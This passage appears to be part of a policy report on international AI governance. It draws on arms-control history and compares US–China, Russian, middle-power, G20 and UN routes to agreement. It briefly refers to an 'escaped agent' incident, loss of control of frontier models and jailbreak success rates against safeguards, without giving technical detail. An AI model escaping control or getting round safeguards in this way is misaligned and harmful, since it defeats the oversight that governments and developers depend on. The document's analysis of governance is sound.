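An unequal offer can also put off a main rival. The Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed in 1946, would have put all dangerous nuclear work under the control of an international body. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work is reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), argue that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. In their view, the NPT became possible only when the superpowers could destroy each other and both saw a benefit in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share a view of what a stable balance would look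 like.

### Did China's missiles end the INF Treaty?

China's missiles were a secondary reason why the United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The 1987 treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty*. China was never a party and built hundreds of missiles in the banned range.

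Washington's official reason for leaving the INF Treaty was Russian cheating. In 2014 it accused Russia of violating the treaty with a new cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. Russia denied this and made three accusations of its own. In *RIP INF*, Pifer thinks one of these, about American missile launchers in Romania, may have had some merit. Bugos (2019) reports in *Completes INF Treaty Withdrawal* that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo called Russia "solely responsible" when the withdrawal took effect on August 2, 2019.

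Other evidence suggests that China was a reason for the US withdrawal from the INF Treaty. Trump noted that China was not bound by the treaty. John Bolton, his national security adviser at the time of the withdrawal, had argued in 2014 that leaving would let the United States respond to China's missiles as well as Russia's. In 2017 the American commander in the Pacific told senators that limits on land-based weapons were making it harder to keep up with China. *Why China Is Worried About the End of the INF Treaty* (Zhao, 2018) describes a "widespread and long-standing concern in Washington" about this, shared well beyond Trump and Bolton.

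Pifer is more doubtful about the Chinese explanation. He points out that in 2017 the second-highest-ranking US military officer told the Senate that air- and sea-based weapons could counter China, and that it was unclear whether the Pentagon wanted land-based missiles in Asia. The timing also supports the official reason, Russia's violation of the treaty. As late as December 2017, the Trump administration announced a strategy to bring Russia back into compliance. Without the violation, Trump would have had a much weaker case for leaving. China's missiles better explain why his administration gave up on repairing the treaty so soon.

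Russia was also concerned about missiles held by countries outside the INF Treaty. In 2005 its defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, suggested that Russia and the United States leave the treaty together, because China, Pakistan, India, North Korea and Iran were all developing missiles of the kind it banned, according to The World's *How Trump’s exit from a Cold War-era treaty could trigger a 3-way* (2018). Two years later Moscow tried, with American support, to persuade other states to join the treaty or scrap their missiles. Anderson and Nelson (2019) write in *The INF Treaty* that the Kremlin decided to cheat after this attempt failed. Other states' missiles gave Russia a motive for leaving but do not excuse the cheating, since Russia could have withdrawn openly with six months' notice. Pifer adds that Russia had about 15 times as many nuclear weapons as any other country except the United States,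 so it hardly needed to match its neighbours' missiles.

The INF Treaty became less attractive to both the United States and Russia as other countries built the kinds of missiles the two had given up. A US–China limit on AI could lose support in the same way if a third country kept developing what the limit prohibited. The treaty lasted 31 years, partly because other countries needed decades to build good missiles, but an AI developer might need only months to build a capable system. Anderson and Nelson blame the treaty's rigidity for part of its failure and recommend better ways to review terms and settle disputes, which an AI agreement would need even more.

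### New START and the argument over China

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two countries used in 2021, so it expired on February 5, 2026. They could still have kept to its limits informally. Putin offered to do so for a year, and Trump called this a "good idea", but the United States never formally replied, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026).

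The main American argument was that a treaty had to include China. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called true arms control without China "impossible" (Kimball, 2026, *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*). Thomas DiNanno, a State Department official, said that China had used American and Russian restraint as an opportunity to expand (DiNanno, 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). He also complained that New START did not cover Russia's short-range nuclear weapons or new systems such as the Poseidon torpedo. China was therefore a major reason for letting the limits lapse, but not the only one.

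China replied that its arsenal was "by no means on the same level" and that it would not join talks at this stage, according to CCTV+'s *China-FM Briefing/Russia/USA/Nuclear Treaty* (2026). It wants the United States and Russia to make cuts first.

A three-way limit is hard to design because each government has a reasonable point. If all three froze their arsenals, China would have to accept about a ninth of what each of the others has. If all three accepted New START's old limit, China could deploy many times more warheads than it does now. DiNanno's claim about restraint is weaker, because an American build-up would probably have given China more reason to expand. Zhao reports that Chinese strategists already worried that their small arsenal might not survive an American attack.

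Washington has been inconsistent about including China. Liang reports that Trump said in January he would make a deal with Russia alone. In September, after Xi's visit, Trump called for three-way talks, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Trump calls for trilateral U.S.-Russia-China negotiations after Xi visit* (2026). The demand for a broader treaty has so far left all three countries without binding limits, although Russia said in February that it would respect the old limits as long as the United States did.

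Russia trails the United States and China in AI, much as China trails the United States and Russia in nuclear weapons. If Washington and Beijing asked Moscow to accept a permanent AI limit well below their own, it could respond as China has on nuclear arms and insist that the two leading powers make cuts first.

### How the Montreal Protocol changed a non-party's choice

Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. CFCs were useful in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. A developing country that stayed out could keep using them cheaply while others protected the ozone layer. Negotiators changed that calculation in three ways:

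- Trade restrictions. Parties stopped buying CFCs from non-parties in 1990 and stopped selling to them in 1993. They also restricted imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators.
- Delayed duties. Developing countries that used few CFCs per person had ten extra years to meet the limits.
- A fund. From 1990, richer countries agreed to pay the extra costs of switching to other chemicals. They promised $160 million for the first three years, and $80 million more if China and India joined.

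Suppose a country would have to spend 10 units to replace its CFCs immediately. If it can wait ten years, that is equivalent to spending about 6 units today, at 5% interest. Suppose also that the fund pays 5 of those 6 units, and that the trade restrictions cost any country outside the agreement 3 units.

| Terms on offer | Result if it joins | Result if it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | −10 | 0 |
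| Delay | −6 | 0 |
| Delay and fund | −1 | 0 |
| Delay, fund and trade restrictions | −1 | −3 |

With these numbers, the country joins only when all three are in place. Trade restrictions alone would not be enough, because the country would rather lose 3 than 10. The restrictions grow stronger as more countries join, because a non-party has fewer countries to trade with. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and by 2009 every UN member had ratified.

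The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-parties but made an exception for those that showed they were following its limits. Taiwan, which could not join as a state, phased out CFCs anyway. A similar exception could help an AI agreement include Taiwan's chipmakers without settling whether Taiwan is a state.

Russia's record under the protocol is also encouraging, because it shows that Russia has accepted foreign conditions on an industry when it could afford to comply. In 1995 it admitted that it would miss the deadline for ending CFC production. The other parties recommended limits on its CFC exports and supported financial help. Foreign donors then paid Russian factories to stop, and production ended in December 2000. The same mixture of pressure and money might not work today, because Russia was poor then and on better terms with the West.

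### A founding member that cheated

The Soviet Union was one of the first states to sign the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. The treaty banned the development and possession of biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. A state that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Soviet leaders then expanded their biological weapons programme. From 1974 they hid much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that also did civilian medical work, and tens of thousands of people eventually took part. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged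 the programme in 1992.

The Biological Weapons Convention may even have helped the Soviet Union, because the United States had already given up its biological weapons and the treaty made the Soviet programme somewhat easier to hide. Russia's signature on an AI agreement without inspections could be similarly misleading, as could America's or China's. Secret AI work would be even easier to disguise as civilian, since the same data centre can serve both purposes.

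*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies, draws the general lesson that agreements need verification. It cites the inspectors of the chemical weapons treaty, who can visit a suspected site at another member's request. No member has ever requested such a visit. In 2017 international inspectors confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared chemical weapons. The next year, someone poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in England with a Russian-designed nerve agent. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Inspectors can check declared stocks fairly well but may miss small undeclared ones.

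After Yeltsin's admission, Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to visit one another's biological sites. The visits ended within a few years, partly because Russia would not open its military laboratories. Even a sympathetic government in Moscow was not enough to resolve doubts about Russia's biological weapons.

### Two navies at sea

During the 1960s, American and Soviet warships often followed one another closely enough to risk a collision. In May 1967, the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on May 25, 1972. It required captains to avoid aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships, keep clear of their formations, and signal their own maneuvers in advance. Each navy had to give warning of dangerous exercises, and officers met every year to review what had gone wrong.

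The agreement did not limit the number or type of ships, and it had no inspectors. Still, dangerous encounters became less common. The navies mostly kept to it in October 1973, when more than 150 of their ships were in the Mediterranean during the Arab–Israeli war. The annual meetings also continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Britain signed a similar agreement with the Soviet Union in 1986, and several other NATO members followed, so the two-state arrangement spread by imitation without becoming a worldwide treaty.

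The US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement worked partly because it was modest. Neither navy wanted an accidental war, and each could see at once whether the other was following the rules. The officers also knew the subject and could settle complaints without involving their leaders. The agreement was less useful when the governments deliberately took opposing positions. In February 1988, Soviet ships rammed two American warships in the Black Sea because the two countries disagreed about whether the American ships had a right to sail there.

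The US–China incident channel could offer similar benefits if engineers met regularly to discuss real accidents. The main difference is control, since an admiral can order a captain to turn away, but in the example of the escaped agent, Washington had to wait for the company's report.

### How similar is AI?

The table compares AI with the subjects of these agreements at the time when they mattered most.

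| Subject | Visible from outside? | Who could do it? | Commercial value | Speed of change | Role of firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric tests | Yes, through fallout | Five states by 1964 | Almost none | Years | Small |
| Nuclear weapons | Partly, through reactors and fuel plants | Nine states today | None for weapons, high for energy | Decades | Supply reactors and fuel |
| INF missiles | Mostly | Mainly two states in 1987, about ten by 2018 | Almost none | Years | Build for governments |
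| CFCs | Mostly, through factories and trade | A few dozen companies | High, but substitutes existed | Years | Central |
| Biological weapons | Hardly | Many states | None for weapons, high for medicine | Years | Small, or a cover |
| Warships | Yes | Two main navies | None | Decades | Small |
| Frontier AI | Large sites yes, their work no | A few companies, mostly American | Very high | Months | Central |

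AI combines the most difficult features of several of these cases. It is as commercially valuable as nuclear energy or CFCs, it is almost as easy to disguise as biological weapons, and it changes faster than any of them. The one clear advantage for a regime is that there are few frontier developers, and that may not last.

Writers disagree about how far the nuclear cases apply to AI. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that the writers regularly acknowledge large differences between the two. AI is software with countless civilian uses, private companies lead its development, and governments do not agree on its danger as they did on the danger of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Critics such as Kaushik, Stewart, and Klyman and Piliero cite such differences to dispute the value of the comparison. Many researchers also doubt that a copy of the International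 Atomic Energy Agency would work for AI, since the original has had trouble enforcing its rules and AI could change faster than an agency could respond.

Hatz replies that comparing two technologies can be useful even when they differ, for example by showing which policies would fail. This is a good reason to study nuclear history, but a weaker reason to copy a particular treaty.

The closest practical parallel is between AI chips and the uranium or plutonium needed for a bomb. Baker argues that verifying AI agreements could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if governments concentrate on chips and prepare the methods early. Sastry and colleagues also favour controlling chips, but they point out that chips are harder to detect than nuclear material because they aren't radioactive, and that a developer can release a model's weights for anyone to copy, which has no nuclear equivalent.

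The lessons of the INF Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention apply best to AI. An outsider can catch up faster in AI than in missiles, and AI development, like biological weapons development, is easy to hide behind civilian work. The test ban is a good guide only to cumulative dangers.

The Montreal Protocol's methods could also work for AI, but its economics were unusually favourable. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, could sell the substitutes, so it had a reason to support the phase-out. AI companies have no such substitute to sell in place of a more capable model. If researchers found an inexpensive way to keep powerful models under control, companies could obey a safety rule without giving up most of their profits.

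## Should two states agree first, or should more take part from the start?

The United States and China should probably agree on limits for frontier models first, because almost no other country can build them. Rules on cyberattacks, biological weapons and nuclear command need more states from the start, including Russia. Governments can make a separate agreement for each danger, so they do not have to choose one order for all of them.

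### The United States and China first

In their Foreign Affairs essay *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, Knight and Singer (2026) argue that neither country gains from a race in which a model from either could cause a catastrophe anywhere. They want the two governments to cooperate on testing models and building safeguards, without slowing development.

The best evidence for starting with a US–China agreement comes from American government tests, in which standard tricks for getting around safeguards worked 94% of the time on a 2025 DeepSeek model and 8% of the time on comparable American ones. If Chinese developers closed that gap, people in other countries would be safer too, whether or not their governments had signed an agreement.

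Speed is another argument for starting with two states. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* counts only about two dozen frontier laboratories across the two countries and predicts that rules will become harder to agree on as commercial networks grow. Singer (2026) wrote in May that a global conversation on AI would require the two countries "to build the foundation for everyone else".

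Chinese scholars who favour starting with the United States and China want to keep the agenda narrow. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic", according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. She proposes technical exchanges on testing, shared terms, and joint or parallel exercises. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, the security studies centre where Xiao works, suggests beginning with misuse by non-state actors.

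American specialists disagree about how much to attempt. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wanted the September talks to cover loss of control and ways to moderate the speed of development, though it did not expect a treaty. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports more cautious views from a Brookings discussion in October. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said arms control was the wrong framework for now because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the necessary data. Kyle Chan suggested "selective sharing", starting with incidents that are already public. Matt Sheehan favoured technical exchanges that need no binding restraint. This fits the phrase "AI safety in parallel" in Sheehan's *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026).

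The cautious proposals could start within months, but they would do little about loss of control of AI. A limit on training would take longer, even if only two governments negotiated it.

One of Knight and Singer's examples also supports a broader approach. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. China first praised the work, then punished him and tightened its rules. Much of the pressure on China came from scientists around the world and international bodies, so the outcome can't be credited to two-state diplomacy alone.

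Other countries may also dislike the terms that the United States and China set. Bessent said in May that the United States would put "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" into AI models and then "roll those out to the world", according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). Cai Cuihong, the Fudan scholar who opposes a closed club, says China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone. India or Brazil could object in the same way to a framework that Washington and Beijing defined together.

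### Adding Russia

The historian Andrei Sidorov is one of the few people who have publicly proposed adding only Russia to the AI dialogue. The most forceful security argument for including Russia comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. It argues that China and Russia would "likely" take pre-emptive military action if the United States were about to gain a decisive advantage through superintelligence.

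Russia seems unlikely to attack because the United States and China reach an agreement without it. The Soviet Union did not attack during the four years when only the United States had nuclear weapons, and an attack today could bring nuclear retaliation. But Russia could sabotage a data centre without starting a war, and promises that the United States makes only to China give Russia little reassurance. An article on China-US Focus discusses the risk that "rogue third-party states" might misuse AI. Russian officials could reasonably wonder who would decide which states count as rogue.

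Three-way talks would be most useful where Russia's forces are part of the danger. The three presidents have already promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, and AI in warning systems would fit into it. Russia is also important to any understanding on cyber incidents because of Russian hackers. It has much less to offer on frontier training. European governments would also resent a format that raised Russia's standing during the war in Ukraine while leaving them out.

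### A coalition that does not wait

Middle powers are states with considerable economic or technical strength, but much less than the United States or China. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, made the political case for cooperation among them at Davos in January 2026. He said Canada was working on AI with like-minded democracies so it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning dominant states and giant cloud companies. India, Australia and Canada had already formed a technology alliance during the Johannesburg G20 summit, according to *Indian PM Seeks Global AI Pact at G20* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

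Two proposals from late 2025 would use such a coalition differently. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, whose contributors include Yoshua Bengio, suggests that countries other than the United States and China pool resources to build advanced AI themselves. Alex Amadori and colleagues want middle powers to stop anyone from building superintelligence, partly by restricting trade with states that try. A shared laboratory would give its members bargaining power and a model they could trust, but it would also add a competitor to the race. Trade restrictions would avoid that problem, but members would have to threaten the United States, which many of them rely on for defence.

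The coalition would still have some leverage. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea supply equipment and memory that every frontier developer needs. The European Union has a large market, and its AI Act already requires companies, wherever they are based, to assess and reduce serious risks from the most powerful general-purpose models they sell there.

Common tests would be easier to start with than sanctions. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back* proposes that a neutral body set standards on cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of control, and that authorised auditors test every model against them. Washington could then require cloud providers and sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face to host foreign open-weight models only if they passed. A coalition could impose the same condition in its own markets. Russian models would face the same tests without Russia having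 to sign anything. Users could still download a failed model from a Russian site, but fewer businesses would build on it.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain hopes to bring the United States, China and other economies together through the G20. It takes over the presidency this month and will host the leaders in Manchester on November 27 and 28, 2027, according to Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). On November 30 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted them to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

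1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check whether developers are managing those risks.
4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham explained his reasons to a committee of MPs (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He said UK AISI had written to him that AI could soon advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though it stressed how uncertain this was. He also said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to Britain's cyber security centre in November than in the previous six months combined. He suggested that the independent experts might work inside the laboratories, which would give them far more access than any UN body has.

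The guardrails are still principles, but UK AISI is due to publish more detailed standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami on December 14. Those standards should show how much Britain is asking for. For example, a rule that companies report incidents within a day would be much more demanding than a promise to be open.

Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, who chaired the G20 after the 2008 financial crisis, according to a Politico analysis relayed by the Greek news site Enikos (2026). Leaders agreed in London in 2009 to set up the Financial Stability Board, which brought Russia, China and India into a group that richer countries had dominated. But the crisis had already hit those leaders' countries, and Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) argues that rapid progress on AI may likewise become possible only after a disaster. In that case, a finished draft could be useful even if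 leaders reject it in Manchester, because they could return to it in an emergency.

Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) concludes that Britain can lead on this but needs the United States and China on board. Washington may be harder to persuade than Beijing. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official said in September that Washington would press G20 members not to set up new AI oversight bodies. The Compact might avoid that objection, because existing institutes could do the checking. Burnham also deliberately used Trump's word "guardrails".

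Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, found British ministers struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. Burnham's government also wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). It will therefore be asking other governments to accept rules it has not yet put into British law.

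Russia belongs to the G20, so it has a seat in these negotiations that it lacks in the SI Dialogue, though Putin may not fill it himself. He last attended a G20 summit in 2019, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Trump Expects Putin to Skip Florida G20* (2026). The United States invited him to Miami, but Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov will lead Russia's delegation, according to Meduza's *Kremlin says Foreign Minister Lavrov will lead Russia’s delegation to the G20* (2026). Putin is even less likely to visit Manchester, because Britain belongs to the International Criminal Court and would have to arrest him under the court's 2023 warrant.

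Britain also presents itself as a mediator between Washington and Beijing, according to Sputnik's *媒体：2027年G20峰会主题将是制定人工智能全球标准* (2026), which cites The Economist. But it could hardly mediate with Moscow. *British PM Burnham touts AI alliance with US* (Carter, 2026) reports that Burnham warned of an "insidious" Russian threat in the same UN speech in which he offered Britain as a bridge on AI.

### Starting at the United Nations

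The best argument for including more states from the start is that some dangers depend on the least careful state, so every state eventually has to take part. Poorer countries can also insist on something in return for joining, such as training or access to models.

Russia and China say they want the UN at the centre of AI governance. During the UN's annual meetings in September 2025, more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures launched a Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do. That deadline is weeks away, and governments have not reached an agreement.

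India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, also wants a global compact, although he proposed it at the G20. He told leaders in Johannesburg that AI systems affecting human life or security must be auditable and that people must remain responsible for decisions. Deccan Herald's *PM Modi goes against Donald Trump's stand* contrasts his proposal with Washington's rejection of centralised control.

Kenddrick Chan and Chris Alden of the London School of Economics warn that rival regimes led by the G7 and China could split technical standards, and that new mechanisms such as the UN panel could lack substance. An open UN process reduces the first danger but increases the second, because negotiators often win more signatures by asking for less.

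### The four routes compared

| | United States and China first | The two plus Russia | Coalition of other states | UN process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Months for exchanges, longer for limits | Fast for a declaration, slow if Ukraine enters the talks | Perhaps a year for common tests | Probably years for a treaty |
| Effect on the gravest risks | Greatest on loss of control | Greatest on nuclear accidents | Moderate, through markets and chip supplies | Small at first, but eventually needed against biological weapons |
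| Fairness | Poor | Poor | Better, though poorer states may have little say | Best |
| Resistance to obstruction | Outsiders cannot block it, but either member can | Any of the three can block it | Good if willing members can go ahead | A vote can overcome objections, but losers can refuse to join |
| Survival of a change of government | Weak | Weak | Best | Good for the institutions, poor for American support |

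The coalition does best on the last test because it can survive losing a member. In 2017, Trump withdrew the United States from the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among 12 countries. The other 11 kept most of the text and brought it into force the next year. A US–China agreement could not continue this way if either country left. Technical bodies can also outlast the governments that set them up. A Conservative government founded UK AISI, and the present Labour government relies on it.

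How much each test should count depends on how soon the danger arrives. If companies could lose control of a frontier model within two or three years, speed matters most, and an unfair agreement between two states may be worth having. If the danger is ten years away, many more states will probably be able to build such models, and rules they consider unfair will be hard to enforce. Burnham's advisers think the danger may be close but say they are highly uncertain, which is a good reason to start quickly and keep the agreement open to other states.

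### Would Russia obstruct?

The main objection to inviting Russia early is that it could block decisions or demand concessions on Ukraine and sanctions. Russia has linked arms control to the war before. Putin suspended New START in 2023 while accusing the West of helping Ukraine strike Russian bomber bases. In January 2024, Lavrov rejected new American proposals for nuclear talks because the United States was supporting Ukraine.

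Export controls are an even closer comparison. The 42 states in the Wassenaar Arrangement coordinate controls on arms and sensitive technology by consensus, and Russia, a member, has blocked many updates since 2022. The United States and several partners eventually adopted matching controls on quantum computers and chipmaking equipment outside the arrangement. This got them much of what they wanted, but only after a long delay.

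Russia still cooperates in some areas. American and Russian crews kept running the International Space Station together after the invasion of Ukraine because neither country could easily run it alone. Tech Policy Press' *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* argues that the G20 has deliberately kept AI apart from other rivalries. That separation has limits, since disputes over how to describe the war prevented joint statements at many G20 ministerial meetings in 2023, even where ministers agreed on nearly everything else.

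Other states bargain too. At the Geneva talks in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts, while the Chinese delegation was more concerned with foreign policy and chip controls, according to Knight and Singer. Washington can also be the one to make the link with Ukraine. Meduza's *U.S. invites Vladimir Putin to December's G20 summit in Miami* (2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio defended the invitation by saying that people who disagree need to meet, and took questions about a partial ceasefire in the same exchange.

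If Russia is invited late, it may reject rules because they were written without it. India, for example, has long given its absence from the drafting as a reason for not joining the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime convention. But including a state early does not guarantee its agreement. Russia belonged to the Council at the time and still refused to sign, because it objected to a clause on access to data stored abroad.

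Russia has even joined a demanding system that others designed. The Financial Action Task Force, which leading Western economies and Japan set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, put Russia on a blacklist in 2000. Russia passed new laws, got off the list in 2002 and became a member in 2003. Staying out would have made business harder for its banks. The other members suspended it in 2023 over the war in Ukraine.

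These cases suggest that a late invitation can work when a state would lose a lot by staying outside. It is less suitable when the parties need information or help that only Russia can give, such as a truthful account of a false missile warning or the arrest of a hacker in Moscow. Inviting Russia early makes more sense in those cases, provided it cannot stop the others from going ahead.

### Combining the routes

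Separate agreements would let each danger have its own membership. One possible arrangement is:

| Agreement | Who starts | How others join | Russia's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on training frontier models | United States and China | When their developers approach the limit | Joins later |
| Warnings about AI incidents | United States and China, then any state with a staffed contact point | By naming that contact point | Early, without a veto |
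| Human control of nuclear launches | United States, China, Russia, Britain and France | By making the same pledge | From the start |
| Tests before publishing models with dangerous biological skills | States with capable developers or large markets | By accepting the same tests | Faces the tests first, then an invitation to join |

Keeping the agreements separate would also limit the damage from a dispute. Russia could walk out of the nuclear talks over Ukraine without stopping the tests on biological skills. But negotiators would have less to trade. Under a single large agreement, a government that cares little about frontier limits might accept them in return for technical help.

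An accession clause sets the terms on which a state can join later. In an incident agreement, the clause might require new members to keep a contact point staffed, report accidents in an agreed form and take part in two exercises a year. Because these terms would already be fixed, Russia could not demand sanctions relief in return for joining. If Russia met the terms, the existing members could not keep it out over Ukraine. The founders could invite comments from every government before adopting the text, to weaken the complaint that others had written the rules.

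Voting rights can depend on what a state does. Twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959. Any UN member can accede, but a state that joins later gets a vote only if it carries out substantial research in Antarctica. An AI agreement could similarly give a vote on training limits only to states whose companies train large models. Russia would then gain a vote as its models improved. The rule would need careful wording, though, because governments might build large models just to qualify.

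An agreement could give some protection to states that never join it. Within five months of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. It requires a party to warn any state that radiation from its accident might affect. In the earlier example of the escaped agent, a similar clause in the US–China incident agreement would have required Washington to tell Russia about the attack tools on Russian machines.

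Observer status is a smaller step. Observers on the Arctic Council, including China and India, attend meetings and contribute to working groups but take no part in decisions. Russian engineers could attend reviews of past AI incidents on the same terms, and leave before the members discussed unreleased models. Russia might find this humiliating if China were a full member, so offering the same status to several countries at once would be easier.

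The G20 offers another way to proceed when governments disagree. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *The G20 AI Prosperity Objectives* (2026) sets out voluntary aims, such as preparing workers for AI, and invites companies and research institutions to support them through an "AI Prosperity Compact". Britain could likewise let companies support the Manchester Compact. American developers might then accept independent checks even if Trump refused to endorse the text, although they could drop the promise whenever it became inconvenient.

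*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) combines several of these ideas. It reviews earlier proposals and recommends a treaty with a compute threshold, above which developers would need rigorous audits. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Middle powers would therefore help to enforce limits on models they could not build themselves. The United States would be least likely to accept the institutes' power to pause development.

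### Safety research that rivals can share

Researchers can begin cooperating before their governments agree on anything. Knight and Singer suggest using experts who work outside government but close to it, such as members of the China AI Safety and Development Association. Exchanges with Russian researchers would be harder because Sberbank is under Western sanctions and many universities cut their Russian ties after 2022. A neutral host such as Singapore could invite individual scientists.

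Some safety research would also help a rival build stronger AI. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, made chatbots less harmful and much more useful. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) therefore ask whether a joint project would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner a chance to do harm. They find that verification and shared protocols may be suitable topics for joint research between rivals.

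Verification suits joint work because both sides have to trust the result. When the United States required some chips bound for China to pass through American territory for testing, Chinese officials worried about tampering and hidden access, according to Fudan University. A monitoring device designed and inspected by engineers from both countries would be easier to accept.

For testing, Knight and Singer would share how to look for dangers and withhold what the tests find:

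- Two countries could compare how they organise red teams, the groups that try to break a model's safeguards, but keep the successful attacks to themselves.
- They could discuss laboratory security and harmless substitutes for dangerous experiments when measuring whether AI helps people make a pathogen. They would not reveal how their experts got the model to help.
- They could exchange ideas about filters and usage restrictions around a model. Methods that need access to its inner workings would stay off limits.

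Even a method can give something away, so the two sides could start with old models, whose weaknesses matter less.

The United States shared some safety technology with the Soviet Union during the Cold War. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) examines permissive action links, locks that prevent a nuclear weapon from being used without a code. Sharing worked with the Soviet Union partly because the two governments had dealt with each other before. It was harder with China and Pakistan because they lacked that history with the United States, even though other circumstances favoured sharing. American and Russian AI researchers have also had few dealings with each other, so even exchanges that produce few results now could make it easier to share a safeguard in an emergency.
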